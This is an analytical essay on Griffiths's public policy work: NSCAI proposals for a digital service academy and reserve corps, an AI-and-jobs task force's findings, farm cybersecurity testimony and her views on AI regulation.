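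The obvious alternative was to spend the money on existing scholarships. Two federal schemes, CyberCorps and SMART, already funded students at ordinary universities who agreed to work for the government afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Defense Civilian Training Corps* also authorized a Defense Department training corps at any accredited college that grants bachelor's degrees, to fill gaps in critical skills. Expanding these schemes would need no new campus, and universities could start with students they already had.

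Clyburn objected that the scholarships were too small and wouldn't give graduates a shared culture or mission. The first objection is weak, because a small scheme can grow, and the NSCAI (2020) proposed larger scholarships alongside the academy. The second is more serious, because graduates who had studied together might have helped each other across agencies for decades, as military officers do. But the commission offered no evidence that this would happen among civilian programmers, or that it would be worth the cost of a college.

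The academy did look better than the scholarships on length of service. Its graduates would owe five years of service for four years of study, while the commissioners described the scholarships as three years of service for three of study. Graduates might not stay beyond their required service, because companies would be bidding for the same people.

Representative Chrissy Houlahan asked whether the commission had checked that students wanted such a college. Schmidt replied that there was "infinite appetite", if they could find the money, and Clyburn pointed out that the military academies had far more applicants than places. Neither mentioned a survey of students. Applicants to a military academy want to become officers, so their numbers are weak evidence of how many eighteen-year-olds would commit to five years in a civilian agency.

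No one at the hearing said what the academy would cost. Schmidt thought it could raise private money and charge tuition, but the commissioners later wrote that graduates would owe no student debt. Both could be true, but someone else would have to cover any tuition that students couldn't pay without borrowing.

The academy would also have been slow to produce graduates. If Congress had approved it in 2021 and the first students had arrived two years later, they would have graduated in 2027. That delay fits poorly with Griffiths's warning about waiting several years. The academy made sense as a long-term investment, but scholarships were the better choice for a government that needed staff quickly.

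### A reserve of part-time technologists

The second proposal was a National Reserve Digital Corps. Technologists would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government 38 days a year, as many as military reservists who serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year. They would advise, teach and develop software. According to ExecutiveGov, Griffiths had argued for the idea that July, saying the government should make better use of the skills of people who wanted to serve.

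The corps would have been cheaper than a college and much quicker to start. It would also have reached experienced people who would never take a federal job. Schmidt said reservists could tell their employers they were required to serve, which would make it easier to leave work.

But at 38 days each, it would take nearly seven reservists to work as many days as one full-time employee, and each would lose time catching up after months away. Clyburn acknowledged that reservists couldn't replace permanent staff. They would be most useful for short jobs, such as teaching a course or checking a contractor's plan. An agency would still have to make sure that reservists weren't assessing their own employers' products, because the best-qualified people would often work for companies that sell to the government.

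### The position by late 2026

The commission kept promoting both ideas after its final report, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, but Congress does not appear to have created either institution. Cooper (2023), in *House Bill to Form Civilian Group of Cyber, Digital Experts*, reported on a bill for the reserve corps backed by Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat. They wanted the General Services Administration to manage reservists and send them to agencies that asked for help. There is no sign that the bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

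This is common for a commission's proposals. The think tank FDD (2020) estimated that about 31% of recommendations were adopted in full, for commissions that Congress had not set up in response to a disaster. Congress could include small changes to hiring rules in the defence bill it passes every year. A new college needed a budget, a site and supporters who would defend it for years, and the commission closed in 2021.

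The government has since both cut and recruited technical staff. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that built software for other agencies. That December the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. They would work full time, far more than the reserve corps's 38 days a year, but both plans have the same weakness because much of the expertise leaves when a term ends.

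Some of the problems Griffiths described remained in early 2026. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) urged Congress to shorten waits for security clearances, train non-technical leaders to manage AI projects and make it easier for people to move between government and business. Griffiths had asked for much the same in 2020. The agreement is not entirely independent, because the commission's staff had consulted the Partnership, a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, among other organisations in 2019. The Partnership also wanted a pay system that follows the market for each occupation, a much bigger change than any of the seven provisions Griffiths took to the House.

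## Public views on AI jobs, security risks and regulation

After the NSCAI closed, Griffiths argued that the whole country, not just the government, was short of people who understood AI. In May 2023 she told Federal Times that the US had 750,000 vacancies in cyber security alone and would probably have even more in AI eventually. In the same interview she opposed trying to control AI completely. That November she warned senators that AI and connected machinery were making farms easier to attack.

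### The shortage of specialists

Griffiths wanted to retrain workers who had the aptitude, teach computing and AI in schools, and let more foreign graduates stay in the United States through longer work permits and quicker green cards. Easier immigration would probably have worked fastest. She said that international students accounted for the growth in people studying computing and would soon have the degrees that employers wanted. Letting them stay would have helped federal agencies less, because many federal security jobs are open only to citizens.

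Griffiths submitted a *Written Statement* to the AI Insight Forum on the workforce, one of a series of Senate meetings on AI in 2023. She wrote that international students should be able to stay and work after graduating, subject to security checks, and gave herself as an example. She also asked accrediting bodies to let skilled technologists teach without the usual qualifications, since there were too few teachers.

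The statement urged companies to plan for the staff that AI might displace. Griffiths thought women in data entry were the most at risk. People shouldn't lose their jobs, she wrote, "when all that is needed is a commitment to reskill or upskill".

That is often not enough, because there has to be a job at the end of the training. Griffiths gave Federal Times no source for the 750,000 vacancies, and the number is weak evidence that retrained workers would find work. Employers always have some vacancies because people change jobs. A total also doesn't show how many posts stayed empty for lack of a qualified applicant, or how many would have suited the beginners that school courses and retraining mostly produce.

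Her prediction about AI openings is hard to test. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that new AI occupations have contributed to 640,000 new jobs. That figure counts jobs rather than vacancies, and the new occupations include data annotators as well as AI engineers. It also reports that employment in computer systems design has fallen by about 5% since late 2022, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects several computing occupations to grow faster than average over the next decade.

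### The task force on AI and jobs

*AI and the Future of Work* contains the preliminary findings of a national task force that Griffiths joined in March 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that continues parts of the NSCAI's work, set up the task force with the chip company NVIDIA. Griffiths had advised SCSP, according to The Global Lens' podcast page *AI and Higher Education*.

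SCSP (2026) announced four co-chairs: Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, SCSP's president, and a co-founder of NVIDIA. The other members included Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, and OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada. The findings are the group's, so they can't be read as Griffiths's own opinions.

The task force reported in May that entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI had shrunk, but that it was unclear how much of this was due to AI. It had gathered evidence from several sources:

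| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| All US employment | Up about 2.5% since late 2022 |
| Entry-level job postings | Down 35% since January 2023 |
| Hiring of new graduates in 2025 | Down 16% on the previous year |
| Payroll records, workers aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI | 16% relative decline from late 2022 to mid-2025 |
| Payroll records, workers aged 35–49 in the same jobs | Up more than 8% |
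| National household survey | Little or no effect from AI |

The fall in job postings alone is weak evidence that AI reduced hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Some of the decline in entry-level hiring began before ChatGPT came out that November.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford addressed some of these objections in their payroll study. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm and still found that young workers did worse in jobs exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations did well, which higher interest rates alone would not easily explain. But financial pressure on firms could also hurt young workers most, because firms can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. The payroll records also didn't show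 which firms had adopted AI. AI plausibly caused part of the decline, but nobody has measured how much.

The difference between age groups matters more to Griffiths's argument than its cause. A country can have too few experienced specialists and too many beginners at the same time. If it does, more courses won't fill the vacancies unless employers also hire people who need time to learn. AI has begun to take over coding, among other tasks, so retraining a data-entry clerk as a junior programmer may only move that person to another threatened job.

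The task force pointed out that companies that stop hiring juniors may later run out of mid-career staff. But it also noted that firms have little incentive to train people who may leave before the firm recoups the cost. A company that does what Griffiths asked could end up paying to train its competitors' employees.

### Poor data and slow adoption

According to SCSP, official statistics are bad at detecting this kind of change because they count people by occupation. A financial analyst who used to build models and now checks those that AI builds still has the same job title. The unemployment rate, which the May report put at 4.4%, would not change either.

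Researchers have tried to fill the gap in two ways. Some compare what AI can do with the tasks in each occupation, which shows what might change but not what has. Others measure how much people use AI, but these studies usually cover one company's product or rely on surveys, whose answers vary with the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) contrasts two estimates from that year. In the first, 45% of workers used generative AI, for 6.3% of all working hours. In the second, three months later, the figures were 40.5% and 5.3%. Use is unlikely to have fallen that much in three months, so the difference is probably mostly due to method.

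The task force thought the effect on jobs would depend more on how quickly firms put AI to use than on what it can do. Its best evidence was an experiment by the business school INSEAD with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them had the same AI tools and technical training, but some also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks than the others.

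This result supports the case Griffiths had made at the NSCAI for training other people as well as technical experts. It suggests that people who use AI need to learn where it helps in their own work, not just how to operate it. But start-ups can reorganise much more easily than hospitals or federal agencies, so the gains elsewhere may well be smaller.

### The final report

SCSP had planned the final report for October 2026. SCSP's *Bipartisan Task Force Releases Final Report* (2026) announced it on 2 December.

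SCSP's report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, is more cautious about entry-level work than the May findings were. It describes the early signals as mixed: hiring has stalled in some fields, for disputed reasons, while AI adoption and job creation both continue. It also finds that AI has not caused mass unemployment. It makes 19 recommendations and calls for them to be designed or carried out within 12 to 24 months if possible. None had become policy or received government funding when the report came out.

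The data proposal is the easiest to defend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run a partnership to combine records from companies, states and colleges and publish continuous measures of AI adoption, hiring and wages. The government would also set thresholds in advance and expand help for workers when the figures crossed them.

A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would hardly reflect job losses among young workers exposed to AI. The May report cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that all these losses would raise the national rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect them, the trigger would have to use figures for age groups and occupations, which the task force says are inadequate.

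According to EconoTimes, the report's proposals for workers include paid entry-level residencies, changes to unemployment insurance, training accounts that people keep when they change jobs, and help with moving house. The residencies address weak entry-level hiring better than more courses would, because they pay for the experience that beginners lack. The report also proposes an AI Prosperity Fund, but doesn't give an amount or settle where the money would come from.

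Other recommendations are closer to the sponsors' interests. Students and small businesses would get subsidised AI accounts and usage credits from a partnership led by industry and philanthropy. This could help people who can't afford the tools, but it would also bring customers to companies such as OpenAI and create demand for NVIDIA's chips.

The task force also revived an NSCAI idea as a Civilian Technology Service Academy. Griffiths had continued to promote the commission's version in her *Written Statement*, estimating that it would produce 200 to 400 graduates a year at a cost comparable to that of scholarships, though she gave no figure for the cost.

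Some economists wanted faster action, warning that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (quoted in Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*). Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", which go beyond retraining. However, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted measures over sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. The evidence so far fits the targeted approach better, and new entrants to white-collar work are the obvious people to help first.

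### Farms as targets

In her Senate testimony on farming, Griffiths discussed a different risk, cyberattacks. Farmers increasingly use tractors that steer themselves, sensors that monitor crops, and software that decides how much water or fertiliser to apply. Each connected device gives an attacker another way in, adding to what security specialists call the attack surface. An intruder could, for example, change the instructions to a sprayer or cut off water to livestock.

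Griffiths cited US Department of Agriculture research showing that automatic steering and guidance systems were used on more than half the acres planted with crops such as corn and soybeans, up from 10% or less in the early 2000s.

The attacks Griffiths cited were less closely related to her warning. She listed six attacks on grain cooperatives in autumn 2021, two in early 2022 that disrupted seed and fertiliser supplies, and 48 ransomware attacks on food and agriculture that the FBI reported for 2022. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. These cases show that criminals attack agricultural businesses and can interrupt supplies at bad times, but she described none that involved anyone taking over a tractor or corrupting an AI system. The counts also come from different sources, so they don't support her claim that attacks were becoming more frequent.

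In June 2024 Griffiths explained to South Dakota legislators in more detail how an attack on AI might work. According to the meeting minutes, *Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Regulation of Internet Access by Minors* (South Dakota Legislature, 2024), she said attackers can poison either the data that trains a system or the live data it receives later. They can also alter the model itself, which damages every analysis that depends on it.

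In *‘Firehose’ of information confronts legislators studying internet use by children and AI*, Hult (2024) reported her example that someone could cause chaos by shifting GPS by a couple of "literal degrees". If she meant degrees of latitude, the example is poor, because each is about 69 miles and drivers would notice at once. An error of a few feet would be much harder to spot and could still ruin the work of a self-steering tractor.

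Most of Griffiths's recommendations to the Senate were modest:

- Farmers should use the food and agriculture industry's centre for sharing information about cyber threats.
- The government should update its security plan for the sector, which dated from 2015.
- The Department of Agriculture should keep helping farmers pay for digital tools.
- Government should fund more research on weaknesses in farm technology, and set up regional centres for AI in agriculture.

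An eight-year-old plan needed updating, and sharing warnings is little burden on farmers. The research money is a sensible idea too, but Griffiths had an interest in it because DSU was already working on farm security with South Dakota State University, using $1.25 million from the state legislature.

Her cost figures need more caution. She said that AI and precision farming could cut operating costs per acre by 26% for corn and by 31% for soybeans and wheat. The estimate came from ARK Invest, which runs funds specialising in new technologies and so had a reason to be optimistic. It was also a projection, and it covered only operating costs. A farmer who saved $100 an acre in operating costs but paid $70 an acre for the equipment and subscriptions would gain only $30. Griffiths herself told the senators that high purchase prices, repairs and annual fees put farmers off.

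Her figures for farm expenses in the testimony are also inconsistent. She said expenses would rise by 28%, or $87 billion, to nearly $500 billion, but an $87 billion rise to that total would be about 21%.

### Chinese-owned land

Citing National Public Radio, Griffiths also told the senators that China owned 380,000 acres of US land. She said this raised fears that China could control American food and energy supplies.

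The acreage doesn't support that fear. Foreign owners held about 40 million acres of American farmland and forest at the end of 2021, according to the Department of Agriculture. The Chinese share was just under 1% of that, and a far smaller share of all American farmland. Describing the land as China's also blurs the difference between the Chinese state and private Chinese owners.

Her better argument was about location. A Chinese company had bought land near an Air Force base in Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 2021. A small site beside a base could be more useful for spying than thousands of acres of remote pasture, which is a reason to examine purchases near sensitive places regardless of the national total.

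Policy has since moved in the direction she wanted. South Dakota passed a law in 2024 to stop China and five other countries from owning farmland there. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture published a National Farm Security Action Plan, which covers foreign land purchases and threats to agricultural infrastructure. It is hard to credit either to her testimony, since the Grand Forks purchase had already alarmed lawmakers.

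### Regulating the real risks

Federal Times asked Griffiths whether anyone could regulate a technology that changed so fast and that people could develop at home. "I don't think we should try to control it totally," she replied, adding that the government should ask where the real risks were. She worried about gangs and self-taught loners who liked to cause disruption, and rules for companies would do little to stop them.

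In a July interview with Campus Technology (2023), Griffiths said that people overestimated chatbots' knowledge because the prose was fluent and confident. But a model can learn good English from false statements as easily as from true ones. She feared that some people would find it easy to "abdicate responsibility to a technology".

Griffiths said she prepared a talk by writing down seven controversial issues in AI, then asking ChatGPT for seven to check for omissions. If she had asked first, she said, the answer would have framed her thinking. She likewise expected a doctor to look at a patient's scans as well as the AI's diagnosis.

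To address these worries, Griffiths proposed that developers make their systems transparent and, as far as possible, explainable, and that someone be accountable for the results. She suggested that panels of specialists could assess AI products in their own fields, as a group in Britain was planning to do for schools, and that universities could have students try to break the systems.

One advantage of such panels is that doctors know which mistakes in a diagnostic tool would be dangerous, while a general AI regulator might not. Harmless uses could also escape rules meant for risky ones. But Griffiths didn't say whether a bad assessment should keep a product off the market, and companies could ignore the panels if they only gave advice.

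The case for broader rules is that people use the same AI models for almost everything. Separate panels on health and schools might assess products built on the same language model, but only its developer could correct a fault in the model. Griffiths came close to this argument when she warned of the risk in "everybody plugging in indiscriminately" to large language models. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches, with strict rules for high-risk uses and separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Since few companies can afford to build the largest models, a government can regulate those companies without having to monitor every hobbyist.

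Human checking has also become harder to rely on. In 2023 Griffiths described ChatGPT as a model that guessed the next word, and specified that she meant the AI of the time. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and having a person check every step removes much of the benefit, so rules would have to specify which decisions still need a person.

Her later statements are no more specific about what the law should be. South Dakota's legislature had rejected bills to require disclosure of AI in election messages and to criminalise sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent. When Griffiths addressed the legislature's study committee in June 2024, she named transparency, fakes and bias as concerns, but the minutes record no recommendation from her on either bill. In a statement published by Mitchell Now, the university applauded Rounds for his part in a bipartisan Senate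 plan for AI.

Griffiths's view on the risk of people losing control of AI systems is unknown. Her interviews with Federal Times and Campus Technology, her two written submissions to the Senate and the minutes of the 2024 hearing don't mention this risk or misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Her warning about abdicating responsibility was about people choosing to trust a machine too much, which is a different problem.
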